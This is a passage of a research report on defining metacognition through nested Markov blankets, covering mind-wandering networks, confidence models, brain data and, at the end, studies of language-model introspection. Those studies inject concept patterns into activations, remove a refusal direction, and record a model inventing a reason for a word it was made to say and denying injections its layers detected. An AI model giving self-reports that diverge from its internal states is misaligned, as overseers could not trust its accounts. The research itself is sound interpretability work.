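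Hesp's agent is closer to the nested, active kind of particle than to the passive kind, although it does not choose a mental action as the agent listening to the tones does. Removing its internal noise would make the senses a blanket between the two levels, because all its internal variables would then follow from its starting state and its sensory history. But a noiseless passive particle soon becomes certain about its own lower-level beliefs, and Hesp's agent is useful because it remains unsure how far to trust its plans.

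People can also have high confidence without monitoring themselves. Flow is the state of effortless absorption that skilled musicians and climbers describe. In active inference terms, it may arise when people give high precision to the sensations they expect from acting and to their beliefs about how the action will unfold. Yet people in flow report losing awareness of themselves. On this theoretical account, high precision can shape both action and experience while the person has little or no explicit awareness of it.

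### Networks that drift by themselves

Oyama and colleagues object that earlier models do not explain why the mind starts to wander, because an experimenter had to bring about the change. They use a recurrent neural network, which predicts a sequence of sensations and continually revises its hidden variables to fit what arrives. The network minimises free energy with one extra parameter, the meta-prior $w$:

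$$F = w \times \text{complexity} - \text{accuracy}$$

The meta-prior, $w$, sets how heavily the network is penalised for departing from its own expectations. Suppose a network with a single hidden variable expects a value of 0 and senses a value of 1, with a variance of 1 for both. The estimate that minimises free energy is $1/(1+w)$, which is 0.91 when $w = 0.1$, 0.5 when $w = 1$, and 0.09 when $w = 10$. Raising the meta-prior therefore moves the estimate away from the sensed value and toward the network's own prediction.

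Oyama and colleagues trained the network on sequences that jumped at random between four repeating patterns. (They give 73% as the rate of switching in the training data and 29% as the rate in the trained network, and call the two close, so one figure is probably the wrong way round.) They then showed it a single pattern over and over, and let $w$ switch between 0.01 and 100 according to the network's average error over the previous 300 steps. The chance of switching to the high value at each step was

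$$P(\text{focus} \to \text{wandering}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big[(\text{error} - 0.15)/0.01\big]}$$

This chance is under 1% when the error is 0.20, 50% when it is 0.15, and 88% when it is 0.13. A similar rule makes a return to the low value likely when the error approaches 0.40.

The network alternated between focus and wandering without any outside trigger. While $w$ was low, it reproduced the pattern accurately and its error fell. The lower error made $w$ more likely to switch to its high value. The network then stopped following its input and ran through the other patterns it had learned, and its error grew until $w$ dropped again. On average, it began to wander 1.78 times in 1,000 steps. This matches the common experience that it is hard to concentrate on easy, predictable tasks. However, the modellers set the switching rule, including its thresholds and the two values of $w$.

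In *Awareness of being*, Idei, Suzuki and Yamashita (2026) used a larger network of the same family to study mindfulness. They trained ten copies on the sensations of a simulated body that moves around a square space, finds food and uses up energy. The networks learned to predict the body's position, cues about the food and the body's energy level, and also learned how reliable these sensations were. Previous modellers of mindfulness had set this reliability by hand or discussed it only in words.

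To simulate rest, Idei and colleagues held the energy signal at a calm, constant value and let the networks generate imagined movement without any correction from the other senses. They varied only the meta-prior, over seven values from 0.1 to 10. When the meta-prior was high, the networks generated more imagined movement and switched attention between the body and imagined activity, even though nothing in the body had changed. When it was low, their attention stayed on the bodily signal, which Idei and colleagues liken to mindfulness.

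The results support the account of mind-wandering better than the account of mindfulness. Compared with the baseline of $w = 1$, high values significantly reduced the time the networks spent imagining no movement ($P = 0.0012$), but low values did not significantly increase it ($P = 0.16$). Free energy was significantly lower at low values, but this is weak evidence of a calmer state because $w$ multiplies a term that is never negative, so reducing $w$ cannot raise the lowest free energy a network can reach for a given input.

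### A belief or only a setting?

Idei and colleagues interpret the meta-prior, $w$, as a form of attention to the current mode of thinking, and suggest that it supports awareness of that mode. But awareness of the current mode would require something that changes with the mode, and $w$ is constant throughout each trial. At $w = 10$, a network moves back and forth between two modes, so nobody could tell from $w$ which mode the network was in.

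In the network of Oyama and colleagues, the meta-prior $w$ changes, and it is a fairly good guide to what the network is doing because it causes the behaviour. A high $w$ makes the network wander, and the network has no separate estimate of whether it is wandering. By contrast, the agent of Sandved-Smith and colleagues can be distracted while assigning a high probability to being focused. Its attention and its belief about its attention are different variables, so the belief can be wrong, as people's judgments of their own minds often are.

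The average error is a better candidate for metacognition than $w$ because it depends on how well the network's predictions matched its input. Shea's argument that reward prediction errors are metarepresentations might therefore apply to it. But the network only compares the error with a threshold. It has no probability distribution over how accurate its predictions are, which a second-order belief would require.

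In an earlier version of the paper, *Modeling Autonomous Shifts Between Focus State and Mind-Wandering* (2024), Oyama and colleagues wrote that the model has no mechanism for inferring its own attentional state and so cannot account for self-awareness of mind-wandering. The published version proposes to fix this by adding a network that learns to predict the average error. Awareness would arise when the actual error was far enough from the prediction. The system would then have beliefs about the quantity that drives its switching between focus and mind-wandering.

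Idei and colleagues likewise suggest adding a level that attends to the meta-prior. They connect this idea with the "beautiful loop" theory, though they call the connection speculative. In that theory, awareness depends on "epistemic depth", roughly the extent to which a system models its own capacity to know. The meta-prior resembles the theory's hyper-model because both affect every layer at once, but the hyper-model's weights come from inference, whereas the experimenters chose the meta-prior.

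### From simulated agents to brains

A simulation can show that an architecture can produce a pattern of behaviour, but more evidence is needed to show that a brain produces it in the same way. Whyte and colleagues mention a model of emotional working memory by Smith, Lane and others in which at least seven different faults led to the same reduced awareness of emotion. Models of mind-wandering have a similar problem on a smaller scale, since an agent that infers its own attention and a network that follows a threshold rule both reproduce the cycle of losing and regaining focus.

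Whyte and colleagues, several of whom work on active inference, describe the model of Sandved-Smith and colleagues as "computational conceptual analysis", which aims to make a loosely worded theory precise enough to build on. Fernández Velasco and Loev report that the model was offered as a proof of concept, and Sandved-Smith and colleagues left fitting it to behavioural and neural data for future work.

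A related 2021 model of visual awareness by Whyte and Smith predicted that a correct expectation would weaken a particular late brain response to a clearly visible, attended stimulus, and an independent team confirmed this. A comparable test for second-order beliefs would have to distinguish them from simpler forms of control. For example, researchers could fit models of these beliefs to data like Zukosky and Wang's and check whether a belief about attention helps predict when people report a lapse, beyond what recent errors alone predict.

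The recurrent networks are a more promising place to look for metacognitive particles than the 2021 agents, whose programmers supplied the beliefs themselves. The networks' hidden variables follow known equations, and both teams have published their code, so a researcher could record every variable and test whether any group of them forms a boundary inside the network. Such a boundary may be hard to find. In the equations for a nested particle, the lower paths can affect the higher ones only through the inner senses, but these networks revise their beliefs by sending errors back through all their layers and from later moments to earlier ones.

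## How does the definition compare with metacognition as psychologists measure it?

Psychologists usually measure metacognition through behaviour, without looking for boundaries inside the brain. In a typical experiment, a person sees a faint striped pattern for a fraction of a second, decides whether the stripes are horizontal or vertical, and rates their confidence. After a few hundred trials, the experimenter can check how well the ratings match the person's successes and mistakes.

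### Bias, sensitivity and efficiency

Metacognitive bias is a tendency to give high or low confidence ratings overall, whereas metacognitive sensitivity is how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two people each get 75 questions out of 100 right. One is 90% sure every time, so they are overconfident and have no sensitivity. The other is 60% sure after every right answer and 40% sure after every wrong one, so they have perfect sensitivity but are underconfident, with an average rating of 55%.

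Early studies correlated confidence with accuracy. According to *The future of metacognition research*, these correlations also change with bias and with how well people do the task. A later measure, the area under the type 2 ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Bias doesn't affect this measure, but an easier task still raises it.

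Maniscalco and Lau introduced meta-d′ in 2012 to deal with this. It builds on d′, the standard measure of how well someone tells two stimuli apart. That measure is the distance between the two stimuli's average signals, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the signals average +1 and −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 2, and an unbiased person is right 84% of the time. Meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal observer's confidence would track accuracy as well as the person's does. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual d′ gives metacognitive efficiency, or the M-ratio. Someone with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.5 has an efficiency of 0.75.

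People's M-ratios are often somewhat below 1. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, the average M-ratio was 0.77 in a standard perceptual task of about 21 minutes and 0.97 in a game version of about 8 minutes. Individual scores varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.38 and 0.54 respectively.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large datasets. To check that all 17 measure what they should, Rahnev altered a few confidence ratings, lowering them after right answers and raising them after wrong ones. Scores on every measure fell. The M-ratio depends weakly on task difficulty and bias. Its main weakness is that people's scores change from day to day. In the one dataset that allowed the comparison, which tested 70 people over six days, the M-ratio's reliability across days was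 0.16 with 50 trials and 0.42 with 400, compared with 0.84 for d′ with 400 trials.

Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as the default because no other measure was clearly better, but warns that a ratio below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that information was lost between the decision and the rating. Inconsistent use of the rating scale can also lower the ratio. The measure also requires a task with an objectively right answer. In *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making*, Plate, Govil and colleagues (2025) point out that it is unclear how to extend such methods to choices that depend on what a person values.

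A good score doesn't reveal how a person arrives at the ratings, either. *Knowing that you know that you know?* shows that people can appear able to judge the quality of their own confidence ratings by using a simple rule based on extreme confidence. To compare these measurements with the physical definition, we need a model of how confidence arises.

### A model with two samples

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, propose that judging one's own decision is like judging someone else's. Let $d$ be the stimulus, either +1 or −1 with equal probability. One noisy sample, $X_{\text{act}}$, drives the choice $a$, which is +1 if the sample is positive and −1 otherwise. A separate sample, $X_{\text{conf}}$, is available for judging confidence. The two samples follow a joint Gaussian distribution:

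$$\begin{bmatrix} X_{\text{act}} \\ X_{\text{conf}} \end{bmatrix} \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\begin{bmatrix} d \\ d \end{bmatrix},\ \begin{bmatrix} \sigma_{\text{act}}^2 & \rho\,\sigma_{\text{act}}\sigma_{\text{conf}} \\ \rho\,\sigma_{\text{act}}\sigma_{\text{conf}} & \sigma_{\text{conf}}^2 \end{bmatrix}\right)$$

The matrix contains variances and covariances, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the samples. The samples correlate because some of the noise is in the stimulus, which affects both.

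Confidence is the probability that the choice matches the stimulus, given the second sample and the choice. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(d \mid X_{\text{conf}}, a) \ \propto\ P(d \mid X_{\text{conf}}) \int P(a \mid X_{\text{act}})\, P(X_{\text{act}} \mid X_{\text{conf}}, d)\, dX_{\text{act}}$$

The integral is the second-order part. The system cannot directly access the sample that led to its choice, so it considers every value the sample could have had and how likely each value was to produce that choice.

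In an original example, both samples have noise with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The system chooses +1, but its second sample is −1.

1. On its own, the second sample is about 7.4 times as likely if the stimulus is −1 as if it is +1. This gives the choice a probability of only 0.12 of being right.
2. If the stimulus is +1, the hidden decision sample has an expected value of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so the chance of choosing +1 is 0.40. If the stimulus is −1, the expected value is −1 and the chance is 0.11.
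3. The choice is therefore itself evidence for +1. Multiplying gives $0.119 \times 0.401 = 0.048$ for +1 and $0.881 \times 0.106 = 0.093$ for −1, and confidence is $0.048/(0.048 + 0.093) = 0.34$.

The system suspects that it has made a mistake, but less strongly than it would if it ignored its own choice. Over many trials, it would suspect a mistake in about 30% of its errors and 3% of its correct choices.

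If the two samples are identical, the model becomes a first-order one, in which the same evidence determines both the choice and the confidence. Its confidence can never fall below 0.5, because it would then have chosen the other option. For example, a sample of +0.05 leads to a choice of +1 with a confidence of 0.52.

In a post-decisional model, the system keeps all the original evidence and adds more after choosing. Suppose the first sample is 0.5 and the next is −1.5. The system chooses +1 after the first sample, then calculates after the second that this choice has only a 0.12 probability of being right. It can detect errors, but observing its own choice gives it no new information, because it still has the evidence behind the choice.

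### Is this what a metacognitive particle does?

In both accounts, a higher state infers a lower one that it doesn't observe directly. Confidence, as Fleming and Daw model it, also passes the test that the five-variable chain failed, because it is correct only if the choice matches the world.

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's passive particle comes closer than the chain, because its joint belief determines how likely an action is to suit the world. The example above fits a passive particle with noise added to both levels. If the particle's senses register the stimulus with a noise variance of 0.6, and each level adds independent noise with a variance of 0.4, then both samples have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.6.

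The two theories nevertheless interpret the second sample differently. Fleming and Daw's system allows for the noise in that sample and uses its own choice as extra evidence, which gives a confidence of 0.34. Under the physical definition, a higher state encodes the correct posterior for the sensory state that makes it the most likely higher state. For a second sample of −1, that sensory state is a reading of −1. Someone who knew that reading would give the choice only a 0.03 probability of being right, and would learn nothing more from the choice. The particle therefore holds a far more extreme belief than its evidence justifies.

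In a nested particle, the higher level gets information about the world only through the lower paths, so its sample is a noisy copy of the one that drove the choice. Suppose copying adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.75. If the copy is −1 and the choice is +1, the correct confidence is 0.65. Confidence after this choice cannot fall below 0.5 whatever the value of the copy, because the choice shows that the original sample was positive, and every positive sample favours +1. A nested particle can therefore suspect an error only if its lower paths change after the choice, as they would if more evidence arrived, or if the movement goes wrong.

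The accounts also differ in how metacognition can be poor. For Fleming and Daw, sensitivity falls if the second sample is noisier, or if it correlates so strongly with the first that both contain the same errors. Bias arises when the system has wrong beliefs about its own noise. If the system in the example believed that its second sample had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, its confidence would be 0.80, and it would miss the evidence of an error.

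The physical definition does not allow for such wrong beliefs, because it assigns the correct posterior to the most likely path. In the Gaussian systems for which the theory has exact results, a second-order belief can be too precise, as in the five-variable chain, but never too vague, whereas people can be underconfident as well as overconfident. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa could add that a state encodes the posterior under the system's own, possibly mistaken, model of itself. They would then need a new rule for deciding which belief a state encodes, since the present rule relies on the correct posterior. The new rule could use behaviour, such as the odds at which an animal declines a trial.

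### Do people judge their confidence this way?

Some familiar findings don't distinguish between the models. For instance, as a stimulus gets stronger, people usually become more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong. Fleming and Daw's simulations reproduce this pattern with first-order, post-decisional and second-order models.

Error detection is better evidence. People can quickly signal, without feedback, that they have pressed the wrong key, and a characteristic electrical signal appears in the brain around the time of the response. This rules out the simplest first-order model but not the post-decisional one. Balsdon, Wyart and Mamassian (2024), in *Metacognitive evaluation of postdecisional perceptual representations*, found that confidence depended on manipulations made long after the decision, and explained this with a model in which confidence relies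 heavily on later evidence. Fleming and Daw, however, argue that people detect some errors too quickly for a single, continuing accumulation of evidence to explain. If so, those errors are also hard to explain with a nested particle, unless they are slips of movement.

The effect of making a choice on confidence distinguishes the models more clearly. In an experiment by Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń, people judged whether a word solved an anagram they had studied. Their confidence ratings distinguished right from wrong answers better when they gave the ratings after deciding rather than before. Fleming and Daw had derived this effect from their model before they came across the data. Their model also predicts lower overall confidence after a choice. Confidence was lower in the experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

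Manipulating movement can also change confidence. When Fleming and others applied magnetic stimulation to the premotor cortex, people became less confident in their correct choices if the stimulation conflicted with their action and more confident if it matched, while their accuracy stayed the same.

Loretani, Bédé and colleagues (2026), in *Motor precision shapes information seeking in perceptual decisions*, did not use confidence ratings. They had 24 people report the orientation of a pattern by clicking inside a large or a small circle, and then offered them another look. People asked for another look 46% of the time after clicking in a small circle, which takes more effort, and 53% of the time after clicking in a large one. Overall accuracy was about the same for both sizes. However, these percentages are adjusted for movement time, which circle size itself affected. It is also not clear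 that Fleming and Daw's model predicts the effect, because the computer picked the circle size at random, so the extra effort carried no information about the pattern. People may instead treat effort as a sign of commitment.

The most direct evidence against a role for the choice comes from a preregistered experiment in *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance* (Filevich, Koß and Faivre, 2020). Twenty-three people saw gratings that alternated between two directions and judged which direction had lasted longer in total. On half the trials, they rated their confidence without reporting a choice. Reporting a choice did not improve metacognitive performance.

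This result is weaker than it looks. People didn't know in advance whether they would have to report a choice, so they probably made one silently every time, and a silent choice may be just as informative as a reported one. On trials without a report, Filevich and colleagues also had to guess each choice based on which key the person had held down longer. Each condition had only 60 trials per person, and Rahnev found that scores from 50 trials are unreliable.

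Maniscalco and Lau's comparison of models of confidence ratings also provides evidence against parallel samples. A model in which confidence comes from a noisy copy of the decision evidence fitted better than models with two parallel streams. This favours the arrangement in a nested particle, where error detection would depend on later evidence. Fleming and Daw's framework can accommodate the result with the right variances and correlation, but that flexibility also makes the framework harder to refute.

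There is good evidence that confidence and choice can depend on different states. In studies that Fleming and Daw review, damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy but did not make their decisions worse. Fernández Velasco and Loev note that hierarchical models explain such results better, while models with a single stream of evidence are simpler.

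There is much weaker evidence that people calculate a probability over a hidden decision state, which is an assumption of both Fleming and Daw's account and the physical definition. In *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence*, Locke, Landy and Mamassian (2022) write that people might base their confidence on full probability distributions, the strength of the evidence, or simple cues in the stimulus, and that researchers rarely test these possibilities against one another.

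### Looking for nested boundaries in the brain

Besides the squares task, Sandved-Smith and Da Costa propose a test in which researchers estimate a system's equations of motion from recordings and then check the equations' structure. In *Parcels and particles*, Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2021) tried something similar with one person's functional MRI data. The person watched moving dots while the scanner took 360 images of the brain, one every 3.22 seconds. The researchers reduced the brain to 1,024 small patches, each with a single number for its activity, and estimated how strongly each patch influences the others. Nearly 60% of the estimated connections were redundant.

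The procedure then chose a densely connected patch as an internal state, found the patches that formed its Markov blanket, and called the whole group a particle. It repeated this until every patch belonged to one of 57 particles. To move to a coarser scale, it discarded the internal states, summarised each blanket by its slowest patterns of activity, and grouped those patterns in the same way. This reduced the 57 particles to five and then to one.

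The procedure produces a hierarchy of blankets, but not the kind that metacognition requires, because it discards each particle's internal states, where an inner particle would have to be. At the first grouping, it also gave each particle only one internal state, which is too few to contain an inner particle.

Two other choices would hide metacognition even if the procedure kept the interiors. The equations were linear, with noise of fixed strength, which rules out monitoring of confidence. The analysis also kept or removed both directions of a connection between two patches together, so it couldn't find a one-way link from an inner sensory state to a higher state, which is the most natural form for monitoring to take. Timing is also a problem. In Loretani and colleagues' experiment, people committed to a choice in less than a second, so a decision and the doubt about it could both fall between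 two scans.

Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues originally wanted a practical tool for dividing up brain data. They write that the theoretical foundations, including whether the division is unique, proved too involved for that, and present the work as a case study. Their method could be a starting point for a better test, but the boundaries it found are not evidence of metacognition.

A more promising approach would be to record individual neurons while an animal makes decisions and can decline difficult trials. Fleming and Daw describe an experiment by Komura and others on neurons in the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain. The activity of these neurons tracked how likely a monkey was to decline, and inactivating them made the monkey decline more often but did not make its decisions worse. Researchers could record confidence neurons like these together with the neurons that drive the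 decision, and test whether some third group statistically separates the two. They could then test whether the confidence neurons encode the correct distribution over the decision neurons' activity, given the activity of the third group.

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's prediction that some neurons drive neuromodulation needs a similar refinement, because a simple reflex could also drive it. The neurons should also respond to changes in the precision of a lower-level belief while the stimulus stays the same, and stimulating them should change that precision. Even then, researchers would have to show that the neurons encode a distribution over possible precisions rather than a single running estimate.

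### What would count against the definition?

The definition would fail most clearly if an animal reliably detected its own errors but had no boundary between the states that carry its decisions and the states that carry its confidence. Defenders could reply that the boundary exists at another scale. *Markov blankets in the brain* (Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues, 2021) applies the same kind of partition to single neurons, brain regions and brain-wide networks. Researchers would therefore have to agree on the variables and the timescale before looking at the data.

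An intervention would be a sharper test. Suppose a drug removed an animal's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but both boundaries stayed intact and the higher states still encoded the correct posterior over the lower states. The animal would be just as metacognitive as before under the definition, even though it had lost the ability that psychologists measure.

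## Does the definition say anything about self-monitoring in artificial agents?

The definition ought to be easier to apply to artificial agents than to animals, because programmers can record every variable in an artificial agent and set any of them to a chosen value, which nobody can do with an animal's brain. The three applications below, to a tracking filter, an active inference agent and a language model, are original to this report.

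### A filter that estimates its own noise

A tracking filter estimates where a moving object is from noisy readings. The simplest kind takes the sensor's noise level as given. Adaptive filters, which engineers have used for decades, estimate the noise level too.

Suppose a radar filter's initial estimate puts a car at position 0, with a variance of 4 square metres. The sensor's noise has a variance of 1 in clear air and 9 in fog, and the filter initially treats the two conditions as equally likely. The next reading is 5 metres. That reading is 2.9 times as likely in fog as in clear air, so the probability of fog rises from 0.50 to 0.74. The filter keeps an estimate for each case: 4.0 metres with a precision of 1.25 for clear air, and 1.5 metres with a precision of 0.36 for fog. The combined estimate is 2.2 metres, with a standard deviation of 1.8 metres. If the reading had been 0, the combined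 estimate would have been 0, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 metres.

This filter's confidence responds to the evidence, unlike the confidence of the five-variable chain. Under the physical definition, what a state is about depends on how the variables are connected. The part of the filter that computes the 0.74 receives the residual, the gap between reading and prediction, and sends back a weighting that changes the position estimate. The residual and the weighting can therefore serve as the inner senses and inner actions of a nested particle, even though an engineer would call the 0.74 a first-order belief about the weather, like a belief about a coin's bias. The match isn't exact, because the residual uses the sensor reading directly, whereas in the published equations everything reaches the inner senses through the lower internal states. Storing the reading in a memory cell before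 the comparison removes this discrepancy.

The 0.74 cannot encode everything about the lower-level estimate, because a reading of −5, with the car on the other side, would also have produced it. For a given starting estimate, it determines the precision of the filter's estimate, so it encodes something about the precision but nothing about the direction of the mean. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa would call this partial metacognition.

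The filter seems to qualify, and it has both the monitoring and the control that Nelson and Narens required. If a radar set is metacognitive, the definition covers a very common kind of engineered system. Anyone who finds this absurd has to add a condition that isn't in the physics.

### An agent with a level for precision

Active inference agents look like easier cases because their designers describe them in terms of beliefs. The simulated agent that listens to tones and infers whether it is distracted comes close to meeting the definition by design.

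Other agents adjust their confidence without representing it. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes one that has to satisfy three competing needs in a simple virtual world. It continually compares what happens with what it expected, and its confidence in its plans rises or falls accordingly. In a footnote, Solms and colleagues explain that the agent does not represent its uncertainty. The uncertainty is a property of its beliefs, and the adjustment is a response to new observations. By their description, the agent has first-order beliefs of varying precision and no second-order beliefs.

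That is a useful distinction, but it relies on the designers' description. If we instead infer beliefs from the dynamics, as the theory is meant to be used, any variable in the program that depends on the agent's beliefs might encode a distribution over them, whatever its designers meant it to do. The two ways of applying the definition can therefore give different results for the same program.

The designer's layout of the computation may also supply the boundary. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, De Vries (2026) proposes building robots whose inference runs as messages on a factor graph, a network in which each node computes only from its neighbours. If the designer gives a precision its own node, the neighbouring nodes form a blanket around it in the model. The robot's chips may or may not contain a corresponding boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues criticised this same gap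 between a Pearl blanket, which is part of a model, and a Friston blanket, which is a boundary in the physical system.

### A language model

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Dozens of layers revise these numbers one after another. When a layer revises a token's numbers, it can use those of earlier tokens. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The program then draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

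Within one forward pass, information flows only from earlier to later layers. A later layer can use what earlier layers computed, including for previous tokens, but cannot change it. It can affect earlier layers only through the token the model outputs, which they then receive as input. In the definition's terms, later layers can influence lower-level beliefs only through the outer boundary, so at most they could hold passive second-order beliefs.

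Even this fit is loose, because in the published example of a passive particle, the higher paths influence the lower ones directly, while the lower paths influence the higher ones only through the senses. In a transformer, these directions are reversed.

A closer match is a one-way version of the nested particle, with inner senses and no inner actions. Suppose an early layer holds two numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1 across the texts the model receives. The first encodes a belief about which of two topics the text covers, and the second encodes whether that belief is sharp or vague. A middle layer passes on only their sum, and a late layer copies it. A sum of 2 means both numbers were +1, while a sum of 0 means one was +1 and the other −1, with either order equally likely. The late layer therefore encodes a distribution over the parameters of an earlier belief, and the middle layer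 is the blanket between them. But the same is true of a spam filter with a few layers, and nothing in either network needs to use the late layer's number as information about a belief.

The randomness in this example comes entirely from the choice of text. For a fixed text, a transformer's activations are fully determined, so a distribution over them shrinks to a point. The Langevin equations assume noise within the system, or at least around it, but a transformer's only natural source of noise is the sampling of each token. A transformer also computes in discrete steps, and it isn't clear which steps should count as time. If each layer is a time step, the "flow" changes at every step and stops after perhaps 80 of them. If each token is a time step, a whole forward pass happens within one step and the order of the layers is lost. One can still define a Markov blanket, which only requires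 probabilities, but the existing results about when internal states encode beliefs don't automatically apply to transformers.

### First-order beliefs inside transformers

There is now good evidence that transformers can encode Bayesian beliefs about the source of their data. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences produced by two interacting agents. Each agent was a simple random machine with a hidden memory state, and each agent's output was the other's input. An ideal observer would keep a probability distribution over each agent's memory state and update it with every token.

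After 50,000 training steps, a linear function could recover both distributions from the final layer's activations with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. The two beliefs occupied separate parts of the activations, which takes fewer dimensions than storing a joint belief. If each agent has three memory states and one agent has three possible actions, a joint belief needs 26 dimensions and separate beliefs need 10.

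Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the belief about one agent with the one a different sequence would have produced. The next-token prediction moved about 98% of the way to that of an ideal observer with the new belief. This kind of steering did not work for every process they tried. The linear formula plays much the same role as a synchronisation map, but they found it in the network instead of assuming it.

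These beliefs are about the agents, so they are first-order. If the agents had been tracking something, the transformer's beliefs about their memory would have been beliefs about the agents' beliefs, not its own. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of data can be presented as two agents in feedback, so finding "agents" in a network's activations does not establish that agents produced its data.

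### Planting a thought

To test whether a language model can report its own states, researchers need to know what those states are. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic first released in 2025, Lindsey (2026) solved this by adding known patterns to a model's activations. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activations when someone asked about dust and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the pattern during the conversation, and asked whether the model noticed one.

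Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials when the injection used the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Injections also did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions. Opus 4.1 is a 2025 model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger ones, so the 20% is weak evidence about the limit of current models.

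Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the sense of agency as Sandved-Smith and Da Costa define it. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When he injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the pattern afterwards had no such effect. The model's judgment about its own action therefore depended on an earlier internal state and, like people's judgments of agency, was easy to manipulate.

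*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how an open model, Gemma 3 27B, detects injections. Some features in the layers just after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions. They suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer no. Naming the concept depends on largely separate machinery in later layers. Before post-training, the model reported an injection about as often without one (42%) as with one. In another model family, the ability appeared during training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training also seems to hide the ability, since removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

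Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar gap between what a model's layers contain and what it writes. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote that no concepts had been injected into its earlier context, although its middle layers contained clear signs of detection. These signs weakened in the final layers. Giving the model a document with arguments that AI introspection is possible raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, and the false alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points. The mutual information between the injected concept and the one the model named rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. With nine concepts to choose from, perfect identification would give about 3.2 bits.

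A model may pass a test of injection detection by noticing only that something is unusual, without recognizing that its activations were changed. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's main experiment "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. They added trials in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had passed the original test, often reported injections on these trials too. When Singh and colleagues offered "textual manipulation" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

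They could not run the test on Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations. Lindsey found that Claude could repeat a sentence word for word while naming a concept injected into its activations as it read the sentence, so it can distinguish the text from the injected concept in at least some tasks. Still, the circuit in Gemma looks like a general alarm. Such an alarm need not be a second-order belief, because it can depend on internal states without encoding a distribution over the parameters of any particular belief.

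### Predicting and steering one's own activations

A second group of experiments borrows from neurofeedback, in which people see a signal from their own brain and learn to control it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) introduced the method for language models. The experimenters measure a model's activations along some direction while it reads a set of sentences, sort the sentences into two classes by the result, and show the model some labelled examples. If the model then labels new sentences correctly, it may be reading its own activations.

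Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, applied the method to conflicting beliefs. They asked Llama and Gemma models questions such as where a person worked, and gave them a false answer with each question. They measured how strongly a model represented an answer by copying its activations into a neutral prompt and checking whether the text it wrote mentioned that answer. The score is the share of layers and positions at which it did. A "belief" here is a representation that guides what the model does next, and it has no explicit probability.

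The score changed as expected. In Gemma, the true answer led the false one by 0.45 without interference and trailed it by 0.35 when the prompt asserted the false answer. The false answer's lead was larger when the prompt attributed it to an encyclopaedia than to an anonymous Reddit post. Strengthening the losing answer inside the model shifted the final choice towards it in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, task and answer.

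In the monitoring test, each model saw 30 questions labelled low, middle or high according to its own scores, without being told what the labels meant. It then labelled new questions. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33. The models reached 0.42 to 0.54 on factual questions and 0.34 to 0.43 on a harder task about what a pronoun refers to. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues injected the false answer into Gemma's activations without changing the text, Gemma labelled that answer "high" on 47% of factual questions, up from 17%.

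Singh and colleagues challenge the inference to self-monitoring. They trained a simple classifier on the names in each question, such as "France" and "Rome", as represented before the first layer. It scored 0.57 and 0.50 on the labels for Gemma's true and false answers, compared with Gemma's own 0.48 and 0.42. The classifier probably learned how common the names are. It had many more than 30 examples to learn from, so the comparison does not establish that Gemma used the same shortcut, but it does show that the task requires no access to internal states. The injection result doesn't establish self-monitoring either, because an injected answer would also disturb a judgment based on the names.

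Controlling one's activations is a stricter test, and closer to mental action. Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums, and their activation pattern for aquariums became stronger than when he told them not to think about aquariums. But the instruction named the target, so processing the word may explain part of the effect.

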